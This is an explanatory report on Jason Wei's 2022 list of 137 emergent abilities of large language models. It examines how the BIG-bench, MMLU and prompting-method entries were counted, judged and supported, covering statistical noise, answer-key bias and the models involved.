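# The 2022 list of 137 emergent abilities of large language models

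## What the list is and what it counts

*137 emergent abilities of large language models* is a late 2022 blog post by Jason Wei, then a research scientist at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. It lists things that large language models could do and smaller ones, according to published results, could not. Many of the 137 entries are tasks, such as recovering a word from its scrambled letters. Others are exam subjects, from high school psychology to professional law, and a dozen are methods of getting better answers from a model. Each entry or group of entries appears with the name and size of a model. The rest of the post is a short introduction and some closing questions.

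A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers inside the network, which start out random and are adjusted during training. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that nobody enters facts or grammar rules by hand. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers often use the same recipe to train several models of different sizes, which form a model family. In the debate about emergence, "scale" means either the number of parameters or the training compute.

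Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Two benchmarks supply most of the list: BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tasks, and MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. In 2022, researchers usually tested models with few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples before the new question in the input, with no further training. A score means little without the chance level, which is the score that guessing would give (25% on a test with four options per question).

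### The definition

The list takes its definition from an earlier paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent when it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". The paper draws on a broader idea, that a change of quantity in a system can change the quality of its behaviour. It adapts its wording of that idea from a 2022 essay by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and traces the idea to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that large collections of particles behave in ways that the laws for single particles do not readily reveal. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the concept across the sciences, credits the formulation to Anderson alone. It puts the 2022 paper's citations at more than 5,500.

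In the move from physics to language models, "quantity" becomes parameters or training compute, and "quality" becomes a test score. Wei and colleagues also describe emergent abilities as sudden and surprising, which their one-line definition does not require. On a graph, the score stays near chance up to some critical scale and then climbs well above it. They call this a phase transition, the physicists' term for changes such as water freezing, and infer that nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

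Calling an ability emergent involves three claims: the ability is missing below some scale, it is present above that scale, and its appearance can't be predicted from the results below it. Wei's condition for listing a task is that small models score at chance and large ones score well above it, which covers only the first two claims. The third is an inference that holds only if a forecaster has no evidence besides the flat scores.

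### The models

Nearly all of the entries come from five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and Gopher and Chinchilla from DeepMind, a sister company of Google. The figures below are from Wei and colleagues and cover the larger models in each family. A token is a word or a piece of a word.

| Model | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
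| GPT-3 | 13 billion | 300 billion | 2.31 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ |
| LaMDA | 69 billion | 292 billion | 1.20 × 10²³ |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 674 billion | 5.54 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 7.1 billion | 300 billion | 1.28 × 10²² |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.46 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 7.1 billion | 199 billion | 8.47 × 10²¹ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.63 × 10²³ |
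| PaLM | 8 billion | 780 billion | 3.74 × 10²² |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 780 billion | 2.90 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.53 × 10²⁴ |

The compute in the last column equals six times the parameters times the tokens, to within about two percent in every row (own calculation). For the largest GPT-3, that is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³. A developer can therefore use the same compute to train a large model on less text or a small model on more. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but took about as much compute to train, because DeepMind trained it on roughly four times as much text.

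The word "larger" in the definition is less simple than it seems, because a model trained with less compute can have an ability that a model trained with more compute lacks. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance, while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models, which had more parameters and used more training compute, stayed near chance. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons, but no one had run the costly experiments needed to separate them. They also say that the scale at which an ability first appears is not a fixed property of the ability. An entry on the list therefore records where someone first saw a result among the models that existed in 2022.

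The reported sizes of some models vary slightly. The second-largest LaMDA model is listed with 69 billion parameters in the paper's table of models and 68 billion elsewhere in the paper, and the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model appears in the blog post as "PaLM 64B".

### One entry on a graph

Word unscrambling is one of the BIG-bench tasks on the list. The model sees two solved examples and then a jumble of letters, and has to produce the word. The metric is exact string match, which gives credit only if the whole answer equals the reference answer. Because there are no options to choose from, the chance level is about zero.

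The graph that supports the word unscrambling entry shows training compute on the horizontal axis, in powers of ten, and score on the vertical axis. Each point is one trained model. LaMDA comes in 13 sizes (own count), the smallest with 2.1 million parameters, so its line has many points. LaMDA models with up to about 27 billion parameters get nearly every item wrong, and the line rises only at 68 billion parameters, or about 10²³ FLOP. On a task where models improve smoothly, as Wei and colleagues judged object counting to be, the line would also slope upwards through the smaller sizes. A forecaster with only the smaller LaMDA models would have seen scores near zero and, by extending the line through them, predicted a score near zero for the larger model.

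That forecaster might have looked at cross-entropy loss instead of the share of correct words. Cross-entropy loss is a continuous measure of how little probability a model gives the correct text, and it was already improving while the share of correct words stayed flat. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo later proposed an explanation of such jumps based on the choice of metric.

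The blog post lists word unscrambling under LaMDA 137B, but in the 2022 paper the ability emerges with the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA. The model beside an entry is therefore best read as a rough label.

How sharp a jump looks also depends on how many model sizes the developer trained. Training compute rises about fivefold between the largest LaMDA model below the point where scores start to rise and the model at that point. It rises 66-fold between the two largest Chinchilla models and 43-fold between the two largest Gopher models (own calculations from the table), with no model in between. A score that climbed steadily across those gaps would look the same as one that leapt. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a follow-up post from 2023, Wei accepts in principle that a denser set of models might show continuous improvement. He replies that such sets do not exist in practice,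 and that the flat part of the curve would still give no hint of the rise. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that the jumps are unpredictable, but it leaves open how abrupt any particular jump was. The data cannot settle that for the MMLU entries, which rest on Chinchilla.

### When Wei published it, and why

The 2022 paper came first. Wei and his co-authors posted it in June, and by September it had appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. They revised it in October. On 10 November, Wei and Tay (2022) presented the work on Google's research blog in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*. They wrote of "dozens" of emergent abilities and did not mention 137.

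The text of the list contains no date, but other evidence places it between October and the end of 2022. Two of its prompting methods come from October 2022 papers, and The Decoder's *Hidden abilities of large language models*, a news report on the count, treats 2023 and the release of GPT-4 as still to come. The list most likely appeared in the weeks after 10 November, since Wei would have had little reason to write "dozens" on Google's blog if a count of 137 were already public. That inference relies on Wei not mentioning the count, so it could be wrong.

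Wei invited readers to email him any abilities he had missed and promised to add them. The Decoder reported 137 abilities in 2022, including 67 from BIG-bench and 51 from MMLU, and the post still gives the same totals. Wei had moved to OpenAI by the time Quanta Magazine (2024) mentioned him as the compiler of a list of emergent abilities.

Wei says he compiled the list to help further research. He opens by asking whether emergence is rare or whether many tasks are emergent, and answers that researchers had already found more than 100 examples. He ends with directions for further research, including better architectures, better data, tasks that no model can yet do, and the questions of why emergent abilities occur and whether anyone can predict them.

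He also concludes from the list that further scaling would unlock more emergent abilities, an idea he calls "super exciting". In his 2023 follow-up, he lists this expectation as one of four reasons why emergence matters. The others are that emergence cannot be predicted from small models, that developers train a model only to predict the next word and never specify these abilities, and that nobody has tested every possible task, so the full range of what models can do is unknown.

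The 2022 paper qualifies the inference from 137 past cases to future ones more than the blog post does. Wei and colleagues expect further scaling to bring new abilities, but they acknowledge that hardware limits may hinder this, that some abilities may never emerge because the task is too far from anything in the training data, and that an ability may emerge but level off before it becomes useful.

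### How the total comes to 137

Wei states two of the four figures that make up the total, 67 tasks from BIG-bench and 51 subjects from MMLU. The other two are this report's own counts of the items in his post: seven single tasks from four other papers, and twelve prompting methods.

67 + 51 + 7 + 12 = 137

The sum is correct, but it combines different kinds of items. A BIG-bench task is a dataset built to test one skill, such as identifying irony. An MMLU subject is one section of a single exam whose sections all share a format. The total depends heavily on the choice of unit. In the main table of the 2022 paper, MMLU takes up three rows, one for the average over all 57 subjects and two for groups of subjects. The blog post has 51 entries for the same benchmark. If Wei had counted MMLU as one ability, the list would have 87 entries (own calculation). The seven single tasks include one entry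 for adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and another for doing the same with four or five digits.

The twelve prompting methods are even further from the ordinary sense of "ability", because they are techniques that people apply to models, in some cases with further training. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Self-consistency samples many such chains and takes the most common final answer. A differentiable search index stores a collection of documents in the model's parameters for retrieval.

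Wei and colleagues test techniques differently from tasks. A task counts as emergent when scores rise from chance to well above it. A technique counts as emergent if using it makes no difference, or does harm, until the model is large enough. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, beat ordinary prompting on maths word problems only from about 10²³ FLOP. A model can score far above chance on a task before a technique starts to help, so a technique's inclusion on the list doesn't show whether smaller models could do the task.

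The 137 entries come from many separate studies, none of which Wei ran for the list. Wei and colleagues describe their 2022 paper as a survey, and in Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and his co-author Rishi Bommasani describe it as an aggregation of results from the two years since GPT-3. Test conditions therefore vary between entries. For instance, the BIG-bench results shown in the paper used two solved examples in the prompt, while the result for the Word in Context benchmark, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, used one. The new work in the BIG-bench part of the count was done by two of the paper's authors, who went through the tasks by hand and decided which ones to call emergent.

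## How a task was judged emergent

The 67 BIG-bench entries come from an appendix to the 2022 paper, where Wei and colleagues wanted to learn which types of task are more likely to be emergent. The people who submitted each BIG-bench task had already given it keywords, such as "common sense" or "multilingual". To compare the keywords, Wei and colleagues also needed to know how performance on each task changed with scale, so two of them sorted all 210 tasks by hand.

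Each task was judged by its scaling curve, the graph of score against scale. To count as emergent, a task's scores had to go from "near-random" to "substantially above random" rather than climb steadily, but neither phrase was given a numerical threshold. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, where guessing earns about 25%, one reader might call a small model's score of 29% near-random, while another might call it the start of a steady climb.

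Wei and colleagues acknowledged that the definition was "potentially subjective" but argued that any numerical rule they picked would be subjective too. They relied instead on agreement between two annotators, who worked together and were both confident about every task they labelled emergent.

The argument against a threshold is only partly convincing. Any cut-off would have been somewhat arbitrary, but other people could have reapplied it or moved it to see how the count changed. Agreement between two people working side by side is also weaker evidence than agreement between people who label separately, because one can persuade the other and there is no rate of disagreement to report. However, the authors claimed confident agreement specifically for the emergent tasks, which are the ones that matter for the list. They also published the label of every task "for full transparency", so anyone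 can recount them. The appendix contains only names, though, so a reader who doubts a label has to find the scores elsewhere.

### When the classification entered the paper

The first version of the paper, from June 2022, has no such classification. In it, Wei and colleagues counted six BIG-bench tasks as emergent: modified arithmetic, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, word unscrambling, figure of speech detection, logical arguments and sports understanding. In the journal version, dated August 2022, they replaced those six rows of the main table with a single row for "many" BIG-bench tasks and a pointer to the appendix. They now counted 67 BIG-bench tasks as emergent, including the original six.

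The journal's reviewers assessed the paper on OpenReview, a public reviewing platform. Other changes between the June and August versions look like responses to criticism. The authors added graphs of three tasks under several metrics and softened their main conclusion. In June they wrote that further scaling "will likely" give larger models new emergent abilities, but in August they wrote only that the findings raise the question of whether it will. A reviewer may therefore have asked for a systematic classification too, but the only reason the authors give in the paper is their interest in which types of task are emergent. In his post a few months later, Wei used the new count and returned to the stronger conclusion.

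### The five classes

Wei and colleagues give the total of 210 and say that 40 tasks fitted none of their main categories. The other figures in this table are this report's own counts from the published labels.

| Class | Tasks | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothly increasing | 58 | 28% | object counting, date understanding |
| Emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | 12% | word unscrambling, irony identification |
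| Emergent with PaLM | 42 | 20% | English proverbs, logical fallacy detection |
| Flat | 45 | 21% | sudoku, checkmate in one move |
| Other | 40 | 19% | spelling bee, Boolean expressions |

The two emergent classes together hold 67 tasks, which is 32% of the benchmark, or 39% without the 40 tasks in the "other" class. These 67 tasks match the BIG-bench entries in Wei's post name for name (own comparison), and he added only the particular model for each task. Emergent tasks outnumber smoothly increasing ones, which is the most direct answer available to the post's opening question of whether emergence is rare.

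However, the share of emergent tasks depends heavily on which models are included. Without PaLM, the annotators would have classed 25 tasks (12%) as emergent and 87 as flat. Adding PaLM, which had only three model sizes, raised the emergent share to 32%. The definitions of the classes make such growth likely. If every existing model scores near chance on a task, the task counts as emergent once a new model beats chance, even if the new family improves gradually. Wei and colleagues therefore describe the flat tasks as candidates for future emergence.

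The "other" class includes 27 tasks on which models beat chance but their scores had no relation to model size. On five more, larger models did worse, and four of those measure social bias. The class also includes three tasks that the annotators set aside because they had too few examples and three more because the test results were incomplete. One of the remaining two is a text-generation task on which an automatic measure of quality came out negative, for reasons the annotators could not explain.

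The last one is called simply "arithmetic". The annotators noted that it was emergent at 1 billion parameters, "which is none of the above categories". Under the paper's own definition it should have counted, since smaller models lacked the ability and larger ones had it. It didn't fit because Wei and colleagues had described the class for older models as tasks that stayed near-random until the largest LaMDA or GPT-3. (Even that description is not exact, since Wei credits two of the 25 tasks to the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3.)

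Leaving out arithmetic made the count smaller, so it is not evidence of padding. But it shows that the annotators applied a minimum model size that is not part of the definition, and they did not apply it to the rest of the list. For example, Wei's post includes a method that starts to help at 40 million parameters.

Wei and colleagues found no clear trend in which types of task were emergent. The keywords with the highest share of emergent tasks were analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Arithmetic and mathematics had a relatively low share, which surprised the authors because some of the first reported examples of emergence were sums. The way BIG-bench divides up its tasks may partly explain this, because five of the 58 smoothly increasing tasks are variants of one simple arithmetic exercise (own count), and the task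 called "arithmetic" was in the "other" class. Most keywords also had fewer than twenty tasks, and some had as few as five, so that changing a single label would move the share by 20 percentage points.

### What the rule leaves open

Anyone repeating the exercise with new models would have to make several decisions that Wei and colleagues left to judgement. One is how large the jump must be, because "substantially above random" could mean five points or thirty. Another is how many models must fall on each side of it. For the 25 tasks that Wei credits to the largest PaLM, one score above chance after a row of low ones was enough, and the next smaller PaLM had used about a ninth of the training compute.

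A task also counted as emergent if only one model family showed the pattern. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, is on the list because the largest Gopher model scored more than 20 points above chance after smaller ones had failed. GPT-3 stayed at chance at every size, which Wei and colleagues attribute to the test's makers having chosen questions to defeat it. The two annotators who classified the BIG-bench tasks put "truthful qa" in the "other" class, among tasks whose scores have no relation to scale. The two labels could both be correct, since they come from different models and possibly different test conditions. The BIG-bench result does not count against the entry, because the rule requires the pattern in only one family.

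A task qualifies if performance jumps in one model family, even if it does not jump in another, so testing more families can only add tasks to the list. Wei and colleagues do not explain what the annotators did when performance on a task rose smoothly in one family and jumped in another.

Comparisons between model families create a further difficulty. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat larger models on 14 tasks, and a more extreme case is the three tasks that Wei, in his post, credits to the 8-billion-parameter PaLM: automatic debugging, deciding whether a question comes with sufficient information, and Persian reading comprehension. That is the smallest PaLM, so there is no smaller one that lacks the ability. The tasks count as emergent only because all the GPT-3 and LaMDA models scored near chance on them, although the largest GPT-3 has 22 times as many parameters as this PaLM and took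 eight times as much compute to train (own calculations).

Some labels also conflict with other evidence in the paper. In the journal version, Wei and colleagues show "periodic elements" as one of three emergent tasks whose scores still jump under a different metric, while the appendix lists it as smoothly increasing. The list of 137 follows the appendix and omits the task. The appendix also lists "bbq lite", a test of social bias, as getting worse with scale, but "bbq lite json", apparently the same test in another file format, as improving smoothly. These are only two cases among 210 tasks, but they suggest that a second pair of annotators would have reached a different total, though perhaps only slightly.

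### How much could be noise

The annotators did not use a significance test, which would have estimated how often guessing alone produces a score as high as the one observed. This matters most for short tests. The logical arguments task, listed as emergent for LaMDA, has only 32 questions, and Wei and colleagues warn that this may make its results noisy.

Suppose, for illustration, that each question has four options, so that a guessing model is right with probability *p* = 0.25. Its score on *n* questions will rarely be exactly 25%. The standard error gives the typical size of the deviation:

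√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 32 questions, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75/32) = 0.077, or 7.7 percentage points. With 100 questions, it is 4.3 points. Reducing it to one point takes 1,875 questions.

A model guessing at random on the 32-question test would get 13 or more answers right, a score above 40%, about 4% of the time. On a graph, such a score would look well above chance. A high score in any one model family is enough, so testing several families makes a lucky result more likely. If the largest models of three families all guessed independently, the probability that at least one scored above 40% would be about 11% (own calculations).

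The 11% figure is not the share of entries that are flukes, because many tests are longer and the calculation does not apply to tasks without answer options, such as word unscrambling, where even a score of 10% is hard to attribute to luck. Gopher's gain of more than 20 points on TruthfulQA would be at least 2.6 standard errors even on a test with only 32 questions. Some jumps also appear in more than one model. In the first version of the paper, the logical arguments task emerges with the second-largest LaMDA model, so the jump can be checked against the largest model's score.

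The annotators knew that small tasks were a problem, since they excluded three for having too few examples. They did not state a minimum, and they kept the logical arguments task, which had 32. Wei later acknowledged that some emergent abilities might be a result of noise but maintained that many others were "very solid". That seems right, but to tell which are which, a reader would need the number of examples and every model's score for each of the 67 tasks.

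A longer test would not remove the randomness of training. Each point on a scaling curve usually represents one training run, which starts from random parameters, and another run of the same size might score differently. In *Defining emergence*, the machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho proposes training a network of each size several times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training) and averaging the scores. Emergence would then mean that the averaged curve has a point where the score changes more than anywhere else. This is practical for small networks, but each repetition for the largest PaLM would take another 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which likely explains why nobody did it for the models on the list.

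### The rule for prompting methods

A prompting method has no chance level, so the baseline is the score without it. The method is emergent if it beats that baseline only in large enough models. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with instruction tuning, in which a model is trained further on many tasks phrased as instructions. This training lowered scores for models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and raised them only at around 100 billion.

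This rule is clearer than the one for tasks in one respect, because the baseline is a measured score and annotators don't have to decide what "near-random" means. But like the rule for tasks, it has no minimum gain or minimum number of models, and the comparison now involves two uncertain scores. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single score, or 6.1 points instead of 4.3 on a 100-question test with scores near 25%. Using the same questions for both versions would normally reduce the standard error of the difference, because hard questions are then hard for both.

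The model size at which a method begins to help also depends on the task. The first version of the paper has two rows for the scratchpad method, which trains a model to write down the intermediate steps of a calculation. The method helped with eight-digit addition from 40 million parameters, but with nine-digit addition only from about 130 million. Wei's post gives one entry and one model size for the method as a whole.

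The methods were selected less systematically than the BIG-bench tasks. The annotators sorted every task in the benchmark, so their labels show how many did not qualify. Wei listed the methods he had "seen so far in the literature". Nobody counted the methods that help models of every size, or the ones that help none, so the twelve entries cannot show whether emergence is common among prompting methods.

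### Additions and removals

Wei invited readers to send him missing abilities but did not say what evidence a suggestion needed or how an entry could be removed. This is normal for a personal blog post, but it meant the process could only increase the total.

Wei and colleagues wrote that once researchers discover an ability, further work may make it available at a smaller scale. They already had an example in instruction tuning, which first worked only in models of 68 billion parameters or more. Other researchers soon obtained similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. The post still lists instruction tuning with the 68-billion-parameter model, although a later result with a smaller model seems an obvious reason to remove an entry.

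This is not a mistake if the definition is read literally. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it, and there are always smaller models, so success by an 11-billion-parameter model only lowers the size at which the ability appears. Wei wrote in his 2023 follow-up that a model with one or two parameters would perform at random on most tasks, so the definition is true "in an uninteresting way" if the small models are small enough. He credited the linguist Tal Linzen with suggesting a specific size as the threshold and agreed that it could be a good idea, but thought that few people were raising the objection.

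If the list stated a threshold of, say, 10 billion parameters, anyone could strike out an entry by showing that a smaller model does the task. Because it states none, the main way to overturn an entry is to show that, in the original model family, the small models were never near chance or the large model's score was luck.

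## The two benchmarks that supplied 118 of the 137 entries

To overturn an entry in that way, a critic needs the scores of both the small and the large models. For 118 of the 137 entries, those scores come from BIG-bench or MMLU. The BIG-bench results are in a public repository. For MMLU, the paper that Wei cites gives scores for the large model but not the small one.

### BIG-bench by model

Wei sorts the 67 BIG-bench tasks by the model with which each one emerged.

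| Model credited | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 13B | 2 | modified arithmetic, Hindu knowledge |
| GPT-3 175B | 15 | phonetic transliteration, figure of speech detection |
| LaMDA 137B | 8 | sports understanding, repeat copy logic |
| PaLM 8B | 3 | automatic debugging, Persian reading comprehension |
| PaLM 62B | 14 | emoji movie, Persian question answering |
| PaLM 540B | 25 | English proverbs, language identification |

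The post's label "PaLM 64B" for the 62-billion-parameter model probably comes from BIG-bench rather than from a misprint. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) collected more than 56,000 results from the benchmark's repository for *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, and their data also include a "PaLM 64B", along with a "PaLM 535B" and a "GPT-3 200B". The repository apparently uses slightly different parameter counts.

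The tasks have little in common. Modified arithmetic covers adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. Phonetic transliteration means converting between ordinary spelling and the International Phonetic Alphabet, the symbols that dictionaries use for pronunciation. In repeat copy logic, the model repeats words from the input in a prescribed pattern. For sports understanding, it judges whether an invented sentence about an athlete is plausible, and for emoji movie, it names the film that a row of emoji stands for. For English proverbs, it chooses the proverb that fits a short story, and for Persian question answering, it answers questions in Persian.

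BIG-bench's keywords did not reveal a common type of emergent task either. Wei and colleagues thought that reasoning tasks might be especially likely to emerge, but only two of the five keywords with the highest share of emergent tasks concerned reasoning, and neither logical nor causal reasoning had an especially high share. The keywords were a better guide to which tasks were still out of reach in 2022. Eight of the 13 visual reasoning tasks were flat, which is unsurprising because the models took only text as input. Flat tasks were also common under the keywords for computer code, long inputs, repeated interaction and problems with several steps.

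### Whose scores the LaMDA entries use

Ye and colleagues found six model families in the BIG-bench results, none of them called LaMDA. Three are versions of a Google family called BIG-G. The main BIG-G models range from 2 million to 137 billion parameters, the same range as the LaMDA models in the 2022 paper. BIG-bench has results for the BIG-G models at two temperatures, T=0 and T=1. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. Wei and colleagues plot their LaMDA results at the same two temperatures and cite BIG-bench as the source.

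In *Google LaMDA LLM*, the independent writer Gwern offers a possible reason for the two names. Gwern claims that Google's researchers were not allowed to name LaMDA in early papers and referred vaguely to a series of large models instead. The claim does not come from Google.

The "LaMDA" scores are very likely the BIG-G scores, though there is no direct confirmation. One difference in training data seems to conflict with this. Ye and colleagues report that BIG-G's training corpus contained 2.8 trillion tokens, while no LaMDA model in the 2022 paper was trained on more than 674 billion. The figures are compatible if 2.8 trillion is the size of the whole collection and each model was trained on only part of it. Anyone checking the eight LaMDA entries in BIG-bench's repository can look under BIG-G.

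### MMLU: 51 subjects from one exam

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU as a test of what models learn in training. Students collected its 15,908 questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for medical licensing exams. Each subject has at least 100 test questions. The prompt names the subject and gives up to five solved questions, followed by a new one with options A to D. The model's answer is the letter to which it assigns the highest probability among the four.

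The first MMLU results already showed a jump. GPT-3 models with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters averaged 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, all close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the 175-billion-parameter model averaged 43.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues contrasted this with two older benchmarks, on which small models began well above chance and improved more continuously.

Wei counts the subjects separately and lists 51 of the 57. He credits seven to the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla: professional medicine, anatomy, and high school statistics, macroeconomics, microeconomics, psychology, and government and politics. The other 44 he credits to the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. These are the six he leaves out, with scores from the paper that introduced Chinchilla, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022):

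| Subject not on the list | Chinchilla 70B | Gopher 280B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract algebra | 31.0% | 25.0% |
| High school mathematics | 31.9% | 23.7% |
| College mathematics | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Global facts | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| College chemistry | 51.0% | 45.0% |
| College computer science | 51.0% | 49.0% |

Wei does not explain the omissions. Low scores could account for the three mathematics subjects, but probably not for college chemistry and college computer science. Chinchilla scored 51% in both, higher than in seven of the subjects Wei lists (own count). Perhaps smaller models were already above chance in chemistry and computer science, so the rise looked gradual.

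The small models' scores in individual MMLU subjects are hard to find. Wei refers readers to the Chinchilla paper, but its breakdown by subject covers only the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla and the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Readers can therefore confirm that the large model did well in a subject, but not that the small one was guessing. The closest published evidence is a chart by Wei and colleagues that groups the subjects into four broad fields. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla scored around 25% in each field.

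Wei probably had the missing scores. Sebastian Borgeaud is an author of both papers, so Wei could have obtained the unpublished results. The order of the 44 subjects in the post is also evidence for this, because it runs roughly from high to low scores, with exceptions that a ranking by improvement would explain. For example, human aging, where Chinchilla scored 77.6%, comes second, ahead of sociology at 91.0%.

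Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects. The match with the 51 subjects on Wei's list is a coincidence, since the list includes five of the six subjects on which Chinchilla did not beat Gopher, such as econometrics and medical genetics.

### The seven subjects credited to the small Chinchilla

The list can credit a model with seven subjects even though it scores around 25% in all four fields, because a few high scores barely move an average. Luck alone probably doesn't explain all seven, since a model that guessed on all 57 subjects would typically score at least two standard errors above chance in only one or two (own calculation).

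Another possible source is the answer key. The correct answers are not spread evenly over the four letters, so a model that tends to pick one letter can beat 25% without knowing anything. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) reports that D is correct for 142 of 390 questions in high school macroeconomics, so always answering D would score 36.4%. By the same paper's counts, always answering C in anatomy would score 33.3%. Four of the seven subjects belong to the social sciences, where D is correct for 31.1% of questions, according to *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023).

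GPT-3's results suggest that small models do tend to favor one answer letter. In the social sciences, the 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 30.9%, close to the 31.1% it would have scored by always answering D. The 6.7-billion-parameter model scored 21.6%, close to the 21.7% it would have scored by always answering A. With about 3,000 questions, the standard error is 0.8 points, so both scores are much too far from 25% to come from independent random guesses. The match is weaker elsewhere. In science and mathematics, always answering D would have scored 28.9%, but the smaller model scored 26.0%. Nobody has published the small Chinchilla's answers, so we can only conjecture that it favored one letter.

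The same check casts doubt on one of the other 44 subjects, formal logic. D is the correct answer to 46 of its 126 questions, so always choosing D would score 36.5%. Two of the largest models of the time scored slightly lower, Gopher at 35.7% and Chinchilla at 33.3%, which makes it hard to call their results "well above-random".

But formal logic is an exception. On 40 of the 44 subjects, the large Chinchilla scored more than 15 points above chance (own count), and on US foreign policy it reached 92.0%. The large model clearly succeeded on most of the MMLU entries, but the evidence on how smaller models performed is weak.

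### Two different counts for the same model

In the main table of their 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues count 26 MMLU subjects as emergent with the largest Gopher model and 30 with the largest Chinchilla model, but they don't name the subjects. In his post, Wei lists 44 for the same Chinchilla model and none for Gopher.

Wei may have used a looser standard in the post than in the paper, perhaps a smaller minimum gain. That seems more likely than that he combined the paper's two groups, which would cover 51 subjects only if exactly five appeared in both. Gopher and Chinchilla tended to do well in the same subjects, so an overlap of only five seems unlikely, and combining the groups would not explain why Wei credited all 51 subjects to Chinchilla. With 30 MMLU subjects instead of 51, the total would have been 116.

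### How much rests on the largest models

Wei credits 92 of the 118 entries, or 78%, to the largest model in a family (own count). For each of these entries, the evidence for a rise in that family is a single point at the right-hand end of the graph, and no larger model was available to confirm it. The next table shows the gap between the largest and second-largest models in each family (own calculations from the figures in the 2022 paper).

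| Family | Entries credited to the largest model | Increase in parameters | Increase in training text | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 15 | 13-fold | none | 14-fold |
| LaMDA | 8 | 2-fold | 2.3-fold | 5-fold |
| PaLM | 25 | 9-fold | none | 9-fold |
| Chinchilla | 44 | 10-fold | 7-fold | 66-fold |

Chinchilla, the family with the widest gap, supplied the most entries. Its 66-fold increase is about six doublings. If the small Chinchilla scored 25% in international law, a steady gain of 11 points per doubling would have been enough to reach the large one's 90.9%. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find the best balance between model size and training text, but they acknowledge that they had no tests at scales between those models and their two largest.

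In the LaMDA and Chinchilla families, models with more parameters also trained on more text, so we can't tell from a jump in performance which of the two mattered more. GPT-3 and PaLM allow cleaner comparisons because, within each family, all the models in the table trained on the same amount of text.

Some entries have more support than one might infer from the figure of 92. Word unscrambling and logical arguments also emerged with the second-largest LaMDA, which gives each an additional data point. Phonetic transliteration and figure of speech detection, which Wei credits to GPT-3, also emerged with LaMDA. The jump in the MMLU average occurred in GPT-3 and Gopher as well as Chinchilla. GPT-3's average stayed flat while compute rose almost fivefold between the 2.7- and 13-billion-parameter models, then rose 18 points as compute increased another 14-fold. At least in that family, the curve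 bends upwards, although nobody can say exactly where or how sharply.

### Where less compute did better

Neither parameters nor training compute alone can explain the 17 BIG-bench entries that Wei credits to the two smaller PaLM models, because the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models had more of both and still scored near chance. GPT-3 used only about 8% more compute than the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, but it trained on 300 billion tokens, compared with PaLM's 780 billion. The largest LaMDA also trained on less text than any PaLM model.

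Wei and colleagues suggest that the kind of text mattered too, since PaLM's training data contained more code and more languages than LaMDA's. This fits at least three of the 17 tasks, namely the two in Persian and automatic debugging. For question answering in Persian, they conclude that a model needed both PaLM's training data and 62 billion parameters, because the 8-billion-parameter PaLM failed with the same data. It is less obvious why either more code or more languages would help with two others of the 17, spotting anachronisms and recognising words drawn in keyboard characters.

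They also mention architecture. For example, PaLM splits numbers into single digits before processing them, which may help with calculation. The training objective is another possible cause. In a separate 2022 paper, Tay and colleagues gave a trained model a short extra training stage restoring missing pieces of text, and this produced emergent performance on several BIG-bench tasks. None of this establishes what caused PaLM's advantage.

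Chinchilla and Gopher make a better comparison because they were trained with about the same compute. DeepMind gave them nearly the same architecture and trained them on the same collection of text, in slightly different proportions. The main difference is how they balance the number of parameters against the amount of training text. On the 62 BIG-bench tasks that Hoffmann and colleagues tested, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. The gap was much larger on some tasks that Wei credits to PaLM.

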